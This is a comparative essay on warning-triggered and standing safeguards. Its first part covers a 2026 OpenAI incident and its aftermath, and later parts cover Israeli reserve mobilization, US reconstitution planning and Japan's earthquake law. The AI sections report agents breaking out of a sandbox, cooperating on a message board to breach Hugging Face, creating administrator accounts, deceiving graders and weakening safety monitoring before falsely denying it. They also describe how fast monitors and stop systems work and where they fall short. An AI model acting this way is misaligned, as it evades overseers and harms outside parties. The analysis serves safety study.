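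Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, but it did not know by whom. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators finally found Hugging Face credentials among the files OpenAI's agents had left behind. They connected the two events on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

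### Where the chain broke

The first step in the warning chain, the appearance of a signal, occurred every time, and some signals went unread. When OpenAI later reviewed the records, it found that agents had probed off-limits systems more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data, had also risen sharply. A few agents had written in their reasoning that the others were doing something "clearly unethical", and had declined to join in.

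In late May, one team at OpenAI saw the message board and the internet access but did not recognize them as a warning. The June responders also saw the message board, so at least two groups had observed the most important fact about the agents' behavior before the company restarted the tests. Yet the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI now concedes that such behavior does not fit neatly into its categories of safety incident and security incident, which may partly explain the failure. Ford and Firestone had a similar problem when each kept its own part of the evidence about failing tires.

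The response failed on 27 June when the responders, who understood much of what was happening, decided to let the run continue. A plausible explanation is that a hacking alert during a hacking test looked like the test going to plan. But stopping the run needlessly would have done far less harm, wasting some computing time and perhaps causing a day's delay. Letting it continue contributed to a breach after which OpenAI held back its largest training run until late August.

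Stopping the test in June would have helped only if someone had used the time to connect the alert with what the other team had seen in May. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI did interrupt its tests, and its staff closed a hole they had found. The response was quick and competent, but it made little difference. Staff had not yet recognized that agents were working together to find holes, and agents of that kind went on to find another.

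OpenAI had enough time to act on any of the three warnings. It had roughly 46 days from the first, 14 from the second and 6 from the third, and blocking ExploitGym from running took less than a day once the company decided to do it on 20 July. Having three warnings helped less than it might have because all of them depended on someone understanding what the message board meant.

The response to the fourth alert shows how much agents can do while people are still investigating. The alert arrived at 12:03 on 19 July, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account for itself on OpenAI's systems. Responders spent the first hours of 20 July removing 22 such accounts.

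OpenAI judges itself more harshly in its blog post than in the technical report it published the same day. In the report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response"; in the post, it writes "should have". Even allowing for hindsight, "should" seems right for the period after 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure but still restarted the tests two days later.

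OpenAI did act on a different warning that summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which the company published on 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. During ordinary use, staff saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. It then built new tests and a new monitoring system. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor.

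### The barrier was already standing

The isolated environment was a standing protection, and it failed before any of the human decisions described above came into play. OpenAI had tested and validated it, but the agents got past it by combining flaws that nobody had known about, then did so again after OpenAI repaired it. The human decisions mattered only because the agents had already got through, so the missed warnings don't by themselves justify replacing triggers with standing protection.

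OpenAI had also switched off other standing protections for the test. In its products, OpenAI instructs the model to stay within bounds, uses filters to block dangerous requests, and has a second model review risky actions before they happen. After the incident, it measured how often a model tries to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym and found that its product instructions and software could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company believes, based on retrospective testing, that the product safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident.

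Both findings deserve some caution, because OpenAI calls the first set of experiments preliminary and in the second was checking its defenses against an attack it already understood. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough. If 2% of test runs would attack an outside system without the product protections, the expected number of attacks in 10,000 runs would fall from 200 to 2. Two might still be too many, because these agents passed working methods to one another.

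OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some of its protections. Its filters would have flagged ExploitGym as dangerous, and testing a model behind filters measures the filters more than the model's ability. This reason is weaker for monitoring, which need not make an agent worse at its task. OpenAI already had *chain-of-thought monitors*, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI found that the monitors it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

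To learn whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards, a developer has to test it at full strength, which often means turning some of its safeguards off. The most dangerous moment may therefore come before the threshold triggers any new protection. *Platformer*, a technology newsletter, reported in *A big week for AI denialism* that safety experts regarded the incident itself as a sign of Critical hacking ability. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, and did not formally place any model at Critical until September, after the ability had already been demonstrated on someone else's servers.

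OpenAI had already tried to rely less on test results. Coulton reported that in December 2025 it began planning as though new models could pose a high risk. It was training models to respond safely to harmful requests and adding layers of protection around the models, and it planned to form a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders. In February 2026 it released its first model with safeguards for High hacking ability.

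The assumption probably did more to safeguard products than prototypes. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model rated High must have the corresponding safeguards before it is released. The research model was never going to be released, so this requirement had little effect on it.

Checking the test for impossible tasks, or giving agents a way to report one and stop, might have helped too. Either standing safeguard costs far less than building a better sandbox. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models in training for recognizing broken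 tasks and stopping safely.

### The summer pauses

OpenAI's first responses were triggered safeguards. Immediately after the incident, it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI announced that pause on 18 August and said the cost and delay to its research were great. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

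A pause after a breach can only protect against the next breach, and only if the developer uses the time to add safeguards. OpenAI used its pause to separate workloads from one another, restrict their network access and extend its monitoring. It made better use of this pause than of the two-day pause in July, when it repaired a single service.

Meanwhile, a separate trigger had applied to Astra, which OpenAI judged on 7 August might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or tests, but for Astra it now required monitoring of all tool use. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

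On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and operating system and build working attacks on both. OpenAI had activated the stricter safeguards as a precaution 25 days earlier. Anthropic had waited far longer without getting a clear answer about biology. Hacking ability may be easier to establish because a working attack on real software is hard to dispute, whereas nobody can let a novice finish building a biological weapon to see whether a model helped.

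### Anthropic's reply

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic held that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic believed these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might make a pause necessary.

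The argument's conclusion follows if its premise is true. A company whose standing protections are already strong enough for its models would lose time and gain little safety by stopping work whenever a competitor has an accident. OpenAI also had two problems that Anthropic may not have shared: a research model that had learned to probe its surroundings, and Astra's unusual hacking ability.

But OpenAI had trusted its isolated environment too, and Anthropic's own models had reached real systems that summer after someone left internet access open by mistake. A company that has recently found one of its safeguards wasn't working is poorly placed to know that its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic may still have been right about the models it had in August. Its delay of a stronger model in November is consistent with that, and also shows how quickly safeguards can stop being sufficient.

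Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed OpenAI's pause. She argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than delaying for a fixed time. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, doubted that such efforts would be easy to sustain. He expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking whether a model is well behaved to determine how long they last.

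### The second escape

OpenAI soon had to pause again, until 1 October, after a research model got onto the internet on 20 September. Monitors caught the escape, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the mechanism for stopping the model failed. In July, people had received warnings and not acted on them, and OpenAI had spent the summer improving the earlier steps between detecting a problem and stopping it.

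Between August and November OpenAI also announced a set of more permanent safeguards.

| Safeguard | Announced | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | August | All reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability or higher; all tool use by Astra-class models |
| Written safety documentation | 28 September | Before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, in OpenAI's view of what developers should require |
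| No live internet access | 23 October | Frontier training |
| Control Room, a central system for stopping models | 9 November | Connected to all research workloads at all times; acts when someone orders a stop |

The first of these still depends on a capability threshold. OpenAI monitors only models above the threshold, but it is low enough that the company's strongest models are always included.

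### What permanent protection costs

The only ongoing overhead that OpenAI has estimated for these safeguards is the 20% extra computing needed for monitoring. If a training run needs the equivalent of 10,000 chips to generate the model's output, monitoring it takes about 2,000 more. This overhead is substantial, but the alternative in 2026 was two pauses in three months. OpenAI warns that the overhead varies a lot between workloads. The figure also applies only to the monitored part of the company's computing, so if monitored work were half of the total, the overhead would be 10% of the total.

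Monitoring also affects customers. OpenAI has extended similar monitoring to its Astra products and expects it to slow or stop some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. A standing monitor produces such false alarms every day.

Such monitoring also depends on models writing down what they are actually doing. Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic scientists, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company was aware of this risk and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely. The agents in the July incident were very open in their reasoning, even about attempts to deceive the software that graded them, so a monitor that would have caught them might miss more secretive agents.

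Control Room needs 35 seconds to stop a model once someone decides to intervene, but reaching that decision takes much longer. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, and its pause rule for the most severe alerts then gives staff another 30 minutes. At those limits, an hour passes before the stop begins. On 11 July, the agents took only 26 minutes to go from first extracting secrets from a Hugging Face server to posting live credentials on their message board.

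An hour would still have been enough in July if the page had gone out a day early, as OpenAI thinks it would have. For faster incidents, the remedy is to respond without waiting for a person. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes one such rule, under which training jobs stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for all severe problems. This would remove the kind of judgment that went wrong on 27 June, but would also stop some runs unnecessarily.

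For slower decisions, OpenAI has promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to an incident, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it. The rules on restarting deserve attention because of what happened on 7 July.

Cutting off the internet makes training less realistic and less convenient. Many tasks are designed for models that can look something up or install software, so OpenAI had to build what it calls an offline world for its models to train in. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, describes the change as a response to a series of incidents. The measure is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to recognize a warning or depend on how capable OpenAI thinks a particular model is.

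Safety documentation makes the company argue its case before training goes ahead. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI borrows the *safety case*, a structured argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had put the same burden of proof on the company, but OpenAI would apply it to the training run itself. If OpenAI had needed a written safety case to restart its tests on 7 July, someone would have had to explain why agents had taken over a shared service and why they would not do it again. Preparing that explanation might have brought the May observations to light.

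OpenAI does not claim to have reached that standard. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects them to be less rigorous for AI than for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings behavior that nobody predicted. A weak safety case could also do harm by making a dangerous run seem safe.

### Testing the barriers

OpenAI had validated its sandbox before July and repaired it before the September escape. It now holds that its strongest models should attack the sandbox continually. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company reports that models testing the strengthened defenses found further gaps, including new paths to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. It is better for OpenAI to find such gaps itself, but they also show that the stronger isolation was still incomplete.

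Monitors also need repeated testing, because a monitor's chance of failing can depend on the agent it watches. ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. Each new model may make an old test result out of date, so OpenAI has to repeat the test before relying on the monitor again.

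## Military mobilization on warning in Israel and the United States

Armies had to divide their protection between standing and triggered forces long before AI companies did. Soldiers on active duty are a standing safeguard, while reservists, who hold civilian jobs until the government calls them up, are a triggered one. In 1973 Israel depended on a call-up that needed a day or two of warning. After the Cold War the United States planned to rebuild whole divisions from scratch if a major threat returned, and expected to have about two years to do it.

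### Why Israel relied on reserves

Israel had a Jewish population of just over 3 million in 1973, compared with 35.7 million Egyptians and 6.7 million Syrians. According to *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, part of the OSD Historical Office's official history of the Pentagon, Egypt and Syria together fielded 380,000 troops. Israel could reach 275,000 only by calling up 200,000 reservists, which implies that about 75,000 people, or 27% of the full force, were normally on duty. On the morning of the war, David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, gave ministers a similar split of 25% regulars and 75% reservists. Bar-Joseph (2009), in *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, puts reservists at about 80% of the ground forces, which is consistent with the other figures if the air force and navy relied less on them.

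A permanent army of 275,000 would have taken one in every eleven people in that population, whereas the standing force took about one in forty. Calling up reservists made the army almost four times as large, but only for a few weeks at a time, because keeping them in uniform longer would have seriously damaged the economy.

The arrangement depended on warning, and Israeli doctrine assumed at least 48 hours of it. Elazar thought that calling up every unit took 24 hours, and most of the remaining time would have been spent moving people and tanks to the border. Until they arrived, the regular army and the air force had to hold the enemy off. In the Sinai desert, facing Egypt, the regular army had 300 tanks, and two reserve divisions were to bring about 600 more.

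### Ten hours' warning

At 3:50 a.m. on 6 October 1973, Prime Minister Golda Meir's military secretary woke her with a message from London. Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Egypt's president and Israel's best source in the country, had told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. The message said the attack would come that evening, according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. The attack began just before 2 p.m., so Israel had ten hours of warning, about a fifth of what its plan assumed.

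Meir met her advisers at 8:05. The minutes, translated in part in CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), show that they still disagreed about how many people to call up. Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, proposed the air force's reserves and one large armored formation for each front, 50,000 to 60,000 people in all. Elazar wanted 200,000, and pointed out that anyone not called up that day would not be ready until Monday. Dayan worried that a bigger call-up would make it look as if Israel was starting the war. Elazar expected people to accuse Israel of that anyway and thought winning was more important. Meir sided with Elazar, though accounts differ on how many people the army then summoned.

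The call-up began about five hours after the warning. Even if the army had called everyone at 4 a.m., the reservists would have had only ten of the 24 hours they needed. To assemble them all by 2 p.m. on Saturday, Israel would have had to start by 2 p.m. on Friday, or by Thursday afternoon under the 48-hour standard. On Friday, military intelligence still officially rated the likelihood of war as "low".

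When the attack came, the first reservists were just reaching their bases. In the Sinai, a series of organizational mistakes had left only three of the division's 300 tanks in position, and by the next morning it had 103 left. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced more than 600 Syrian ones. About 600 Israeli soldiers died in the first 30 hours, nearly a quarter of the 2,569 Israel lost in the war.

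The reserves arrived roughly on schedule. By Sunday evening, about a day and a half after the call-up began, enough had reached both fronts to prevent further advances. Israel had estimated its build time fairly well but had badly misjudged its lead time. It was also lucky that Egypt planned to take only a strip about 10 kilometers wide and stopped there, when Israel had almost nothing left to block a deeper advance.

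Some problems appeared only when the army called up everyone at once. Dayan's assistant, Zvi Tzur, reported on the second day that the army had too few vehicles for carrying tanks, because it had never needed to move them all in half a day. Crews drove the tanks to the front instead, which wore out the tracks. One commander had 60 tanks and nobody to operate them.

Israel's standing protection also failed. Its system for pouring fuel into the Suez Canal and setting it alight did not work. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the war, found that the army had no proper plan for the regulars to hold off an all-out attack alone. Elazar had put the regular army on high alert on Friday and reinforced the front lines. But INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* concludes that he and Dayan misjudged the risk that the regular army would struggle until the reserves came. Dayan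 testified that he had believed since May that the existing forces could contain a first attack. That belief made it seem safe to wait before calling up the reserves. According to JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*, Elazar later conceded that calling them up 24 or 48 hours earlier would have changed the war and reduced casualties.

### The false alarm in May

Israel mobilized some reservists in May 1973 because it expected an attack, which did not come. People often cite the expense of that alert to explain why Israel delayed mobilizing in October. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

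In the minutes of 6 October, Dayan objected to a large call-up on diplomatic grounds and did not mention money. Meir seems to have had earlier alarms in mind, since she asked the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, "There were dates and talks. Is it different this time?" Zeira replied that it was, but he still doubted that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would go to war.

Cost probably mattered more in the days before the war, when there was still time to complete a call-up. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* describes how Elazar's deputy, Israel Tal, tried to persuade him to call up reserves. Tal argued that an unnecessary call-up would waste money and spoil some people's holidays, whereas wrongly deciding against one would lead to disaster.

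Tal's argument can be put as a formula. Let C be the cost of a call-up, L the extra loss if the enemy attacks while the reserves are at home, and p the probability of attack. A call-up is worth its cost when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If L is 50 times C, Israel should have called up its reserves whenever the probability of war was above 2%, and an official estimate of "low" does not rule out a probability that high. This policy would have been worthwhile even with dozens of needless call-ups for every necessary one.

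The formula is too simple because it treats every alarm as separate. Egypt had been holding large exercises near the canal every year, partly to get Israeli analysts used to seeing troops there. An enemy that can easily set off alarms can force the defender to either mobilize each time or learn to ignore them. A sensible threshold for such a large danger produces many false alarms, so the May alert did not prove that Israel's threshold was too low. But people who have just mobilized for a false alarm are less willing to do it again.

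### Disbelief, ambiguity and slipped dates

In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1982) argues that surprise attacks succeed mainly because political leaders do not believe the warnings they receive, rather than because intelligence services fail to warn them. Stalin had ample notice of the German invasion in 1941 but thought he could prevent it by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. Dayan's worry about appearing to start a war was similar but milder.

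Israel in 1973 fits only part of this thesis. There were plenty of signals, including a warning from King Hussein of Jordan to Meir ten days before the war and military intelligence's own observation of both armies massing on the borders. But much of the disbelief was inside the intelligence service. Its leaders held that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could reach Israeli air bases and missiles that could deter Israel from striking back deep inside Egypt. Egypt had neither, so they explained away the signs of an attack. The Agranat Commission blamed the military and largely cleared the politicians, which caused such public anger that Meir and Dayan eventually resigned.

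In INSS's *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, Azar Gat attributes such failures to political leaders as well as intelligence agencies. Betts's claim is probably safer if it covers anyone who can stop a warning from leading to action. At OpenAI in June 2026, those people were the on-call staff who let the ExploitGym run continue.

Regan Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that military planners make matters worse by waiting for a warning that nobody could misread. She describes a meeting where US officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and ended up disagreeing more than when they started. In 1973, Israel had a loosely defined warning sign, but it was the wrong one. Its intelligence chief watched Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign, while Egypt prepared to cross the Suez Canal on the ground under the protection of anti-aircraft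 missiles.

Copple's other main case is Pearl Harbor. The US Navy had sent a war warning ten days earlier, and about an hour before the attack, radar operators in Hawaii saw aircraft approaching. The duty officer assumed they were American bombers and told the operators to disregard them. Copple recommends that plans start from ambiguous warning, meaning an enemy's visible readiness to attack, rather than require proof that it has decided to.

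Copple's claim that there have been dozens of failures for every success is an impression, since she does not count them. Successes are also easy to overlook, as Paté-Cornell pointed out. Copple does include one clear success, the American and British intelligence services' warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months before it began in February 2022. Germany and France were still caught off guard because they did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious, which supports Betts's argument.

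Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. Israel's ten-hour warning is hard to classify this way because it came too late for the plan but still allowed the reserves to reach the Golan Heights in time to stop the Syrians.

An accurate warning of an attack can look wrong because attackers often change the date. *Strategic Warning*, an article by the veteran US warning analyst Cynthia Grabo that the CIA has released, cites a 1969 study by the deception researcher Barton Whaley of 162 attacks with planned dates. About 44% were delayed, 5% came early and 51% took place on schedule. A spy who accurately reported the original date would therefore have seemed wrong about half the time. The percentages add up to 100, so they appear to exclude cancelled attacks. Including those would increase the share of accurate warnings that looked false.

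Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on western Europe 29 times. A senior German intelligence officer told the Dutch about nearly every date, from November 1939 to the actual one in May 1940. By then the Dutch had heard so many warnings that they did not put their forces on alert. In 1969, US analysts forecast a North Vietnamese offensive in Laos for eight weeks running. They then dropped the forecast because their readers had begun to doubt it, though they still thought it was right. The offensive came in February 1970, four months after the first prediction.

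Delays are especially a problem for a force that is expensive to keep ready. In the earlier example, a call-up was worth its cost if the probability of war was above 2%. If that cost covered one week and the attack came three weeks later than expected, Israel would have to pay four times as much, and the call-up would be worth it only if the probability was above 8%. The government might send everyone home just before the attack. Grabo advises concentrating on whether an enemy is preparing to attack, which analysts can often judge well, and placing much less trust in forecasts of when the attack will come. This advice is useful only if a country can keep up its first response to a warning for months.

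### October 2023 and the size of the army

Fifty years later, Israel was again relying on early warning, this time about Hamas in Gaza. Its intelligence services had obtained the plan for the 7 October 2023 attack more than a year beforehand but judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) points to leaders' worldviews and their overconfidence in technology, which they expected to warn them of an attack and, if it didn't, to help defend the border in the first hours.

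The border barrier was a standing safeguard, and it failed within moments. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, argues in JCFA's *The Changes Required in Israel's Security Concept* that the army relied too heavily on the barrier and that the division behind it had not prepared for its collapse. A barrier that delays attackers is of little use unless forces are ready to respond during the delay.

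Efraim Inbar, writing for the Israeli think tank JISS, concludes that warning and deterrence are too prone to error to be the main basis of Israel's defense. He wants a larger standing army on the borders, with more reservists in border settlements, and accepts that paying for it may mean cutting social services. Kuperwasser also wants a larger army, but puts more weight on preventing enemies from building up forces near Israel, partly by holding buffer zones in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria.

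Levite (2024), in *Israeli Security After October 7*, expects Israel to move in both directions and is more explicit about the drawbacks. Posting more troops forward would mean longer conscription, more reserve duty each year, a much larger defense budget and more strain on the whole economy. Much the same burdens originally led Israel to rely on reserves.

A government that wants to strike first still needs warning of what the enemy is about to do, and it must be willing to act on that warning. In 1973 Elazar proposed an air strike a few hours before the war, but Meir refused because she expected to need American help and did not want Israel to look like the aggressor. Suppressing every build-up depends less on predicting a particular attack, but it requires continual military action and places much of the burden on people across the border. A larger standing force is easiest to justify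 where an attacker can reach civilians within minutes, because no reserve can arrive that fast. Farther from the border, the year-round expense is harder to justify.

Some Israeli analysts still hope to improve the warning itself. INSS's *Strategic Surprise*, a reply to Gat, proposes better preparation by the intelligence services instead of treating surprise as almost inevitable. Israel tried this after 1973 by setting up a unit to challenge accepted assessments. Inbar writes that by 2023 the unit's work had become a ritual. Better intelligence is worth having, but Israel's experience is a reason not to make the first hours of defense depend on it.

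### Two years' notice in the United States

For much of the Cold War, NATO planned for a war in Europe at about two weeks' notice. Tritten (1991), in *America's New National Security Strategy*, divides this into a few days to detect an invasion, a few more to decide what to do, and around ten to mobilize and bring the first American reinforcements across the Atlantic. In August 1990, President George H. W. Bush announced a different approach. Soviet forces were withdrawing from eastern Europe, and US intelligence judged that Moscow would need at least one to two years to regain the ability to attack across the continent.

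The United States would therefore disband forces it kept only for such a war, and rebuild them if the danger returned. Planners called this *reconstitution*. Mobilization calls up existing units, whereas reconstitution means recruiting and equipping new ones and restarting the factories that supply them. The two-year assumption did not cover nuclear attack, which could come with only minutes' warning.

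Defense spending was due to fall by about 25%, and the army would shrink from 18 active divisions to 12. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The New Defense Strategy* (1991) reports a planned cut in active-duty personnel from 2.1 million to 1.6 million. As a compromise, the army would keep two "cadre" divisions, with all their equipment but few of their people.

The plan could work only if everything essential could be rebuilt within two years. Estimates from the time suggest this would have been difficult.

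| What had to be made ready | Warning assumed | Estimated time needed |
|---|---|---|
| All Israeli reserve units, 1973 | 48 hours | 24 hours to call up, plus travel to the front |
| First US reinforcements for Europe, Cold War | About 14 days, including detection and decision | About 10 days |
| US cadre divisions, 1991 plan | 2 years | 12 to 18 months |
| First critical items from US industry | 2 years | 6 to 24 months |
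| US production lines that had closed, by the end of 1997 | 2 years | 2 to 4 years to return to 1990 output |

Building equipment whose production lines had closed would take at least as long as the lead time, even if politicians acted at once. Tritten doubted that they would, and expected democracies to delay while they argued over ambiguous evidence, to deny that anything important had changed, and sometimes to suppress findings that contradicted their policy. It was also unclear whether the two years would begin when intelligence agencies noticed a threat, when the US government accepted it, or when all of NATO did. If agreement took eight months, the remaining 16 would be enough for a cadre division that needed 12 months but not for one that needed 18.

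General John Galvin, NATO's commander in Europe, suggested considering the period from September 1939 to December 1941. The United States had 27 months of very clear warning between the outbreak of war in Europe and the attack on Pearl Harbor.

As the expected warning grew longer, preparing to use it seemed less urgent. By May 1992, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, was writing of eight to ten years' warning before a new global threat. Tritten (1994), in *Let's Put "War" Back Into Warfighting*, reports that the Clinton administration virtually stopped planning for reconstitution.

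In hindsight, cutting the forces was a good bet. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, no global war followed, and the United States avoided paying for an army it didn't need. Dropping the plan to rebuild is harder to defend. Tritten asked for a modest staff and very little money to keep planning how the country would rearm. Abandoning that work saved very little compared with disbanding divisions, and a country without such plans will take longer to respond when a warning comes.

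### Rehearsals and the National Guard

An exercise can reveal whether a triggered safeguard works before it is needed. In 1978 the United States ran Nifty Nugget, in which 24 military commands and 30 civilian agencies spent three weeks practicing how to reinforce Europe. Green (2025) reports in *If War Came, How Quickly Could We Mobilize Our Reserves?* that the exercise exposed poor readiness and too little transport by sea and air. A companion exercise found that industry could not supply new equipment in the early months of a war that began with little warning.

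The U.S. government responded by registering young men for a possible draft, holding mobilization exercises every two years and investing in transport. An exercise was enough to prompt these useful changes, whereas Israel learned about its shortage of tank carriers during a war.

Green says that the country has not held a full-scale mobilization exercise focused on one region since then, and infers that it is largely unable to mobilize its reserves quickly on a large scale. He is arguing for more preparation, and the many smaller call-ups after 2001 are some evidence of competence. But calling up units in turn does not test whether ships, railways and training grounds can handle all of them at once.

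The Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991 was a partial test. The United States called up about a quarter of a million members of the National Guard and reserves, and most performed well. The exceptions were three National Guard "roundout" brigades, combat units meant to bring active army divisions up to full strength in wartime, which the army found it could not send to the war zone without further preparation. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said this called for a minor adjustment in assumptions about how ready such brigades were. The Joint Chiefs went further and concluded that the brigades could not respond to a crisis with little or no notice.

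A combat brigade is probably one of the hardest units to keep in reserve. A pilot or a truck driver may use the same skills in a civilian job, but a brigade's thousands of soldiers have to practice fighting together, and part-time service leaves little time for that. So how well a triggered safeguard works can depend on which task planners give it.

Reserves are attractive because they cost less in peacetime, when most members are paid for only part of the year. Suppose a reserve brigade costs a third as much as an active one. A budget for 12 active brigades could then buy six active and 18 reserve brigades instead, a force twice as large if there is enough warning to train the reserves. Without that warning, only the six active brigades could fight, half as many as in the all-active force. More training in peacetime would reduce the warning needed, but it would also raise the cost of each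 reserve brigade toward that of an active one.

The Pentagon had a similar problem moving its forces. After the Gulf War, it simulated a major crisis in the Middle East, and getting everything into place took 49 days, a week longer than the scenario allowed. Even if the active units had been fully ready to fight, they would have arrived late.

### Graduated mobilization

A country can respond to ambiguous warning with measures short of full mobilization. Fred Iklé, a former senior Pentagon official, proposed a series of alert levels for industry, similar to those that armed forces use. Each level would trigger specific actions, paid for from crisis budgets prepared in advance. The government might, for example, order parts that take a long time to make without moving any troops.

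Early steps like these save time later at little cost. If rearming takes 24 months, and the first nine go on contracts, tools and materials, a government that does this work on weak evidence needs only 15 more months once the evidence is strong. If the threat fades, the government has spent some money on materials and plans. Such steps are also less likely to provoke an enemy, because ordering parts does not immediately increase a country's military strength. This lower risk of provocation would have answered part of Dayan's objection to a large call-up.

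The US government adopted a program called Graduated Mobilization Response in 1987 to support mobilization for crises and war with its existing forces. Tritten wanted something similar for reconstitution and suggested agreeing on contracts ahead of time. He also warned that the government would need to keep track of money it could divert quickly. Without that money, an official could declare a higher alert level without changing anything in the factories.

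A graduated response can stop at a step that is too small. On 5 October 1973, Israel put its regular army on high alert, a sensible early step that cost far less than calling up 200,000 people. But the alert was not enough to withstand the attack that followed, and leaders may have felt less pressure to do more because they had already done something. Each further step also needs someone to recognize a stronger warning and act on it. Early steps therefore work best when they shorten later ones, for example by moving tank carriers into position before the reservists arrive.

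Graduated steps help less when warning time shrinks faster than a country can reduce its build time. Australia long planned on having ten years' warning of a major conflict. According to its National Defence Strategy, as quoted in the Australian defense publication The Forge, the country "no longer has the luxury" of that window. Anthropic dealt with a similar gap by dropping its unilateral promise of security against state-backed attackers. A government cannot drop the defense of its territory, so Australia has to order anything that takes most of a decade to build before it knows whether there will be a war.

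## Japan's earthquake-prediction law

Japan's Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act of 1978 was in effect an if-then commitment. If instruments showed that a great earthquake was about to strike the Tokai region, on the coast between Tokyo and Nagoya, the prime minister would declare a warning and much of the region would shut down. The law relied on scientists finding signs in the ground before the earthquake.

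Scientists had good reason to worry about Tokai. Off Japan's Pacific coast, one tectonic plate slides under another along the Nankai Trough. The plates stick for decades and then slip, causing great earthquakes. The Cabinet Office's *東海地震対策について*, an overview from about 2011, puts the usual interval between these earthquakes at 100 to 150 years. Earthquakes in 1944 and 1946 released the strain farther west, but the Tokai end had not ruptured since 1854. Kiyoo Mogi, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, pointed this out in 1969, and press coverage of another scientist's report in 1976 alarmed people in the region.

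It is much easier to say that an earthquake is likely within decades than that it will come this week. Mogi (2004) explains in *Two grave issues concerning the expected Tokai Earthquake* that the law assumed scientists could do both, because unmistakable warning signs would appear over a wide area.

### From the instruments to the prime minister

The government installed instruments across the region. The Cabinet Office's *東海地震対応* lists about 210 seismometers, 50 tiltmeters and 40 strainmeters, which measure how far rock is being squeezed or stretched. The Japan Meteorological Agency watched the data around the clock. If its staff saw something abnormal, they would convene a panel of experts, the Earthquake Assessment Committee. If the panel judged that an earthquake was imminent, the agency's director general would tell the prime minister, who would call a cabinet meeting and decide whether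 to issue the declaration.

After that, everyone would follow plans made years before. Bullet trains and expressway traffic through the region would stop, cutting Tokyo's main land routes to Nagoya and Osaka. Banks, post offices, department stores and supermarkets would close, hospitals would turn away outpatients, and schools would send children home. Mogi, who sat on the panel from the start and chaired it from 1991, compared these measures to martial law and doubted that the country could bear them for more than a few days.

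### What one day would have cost

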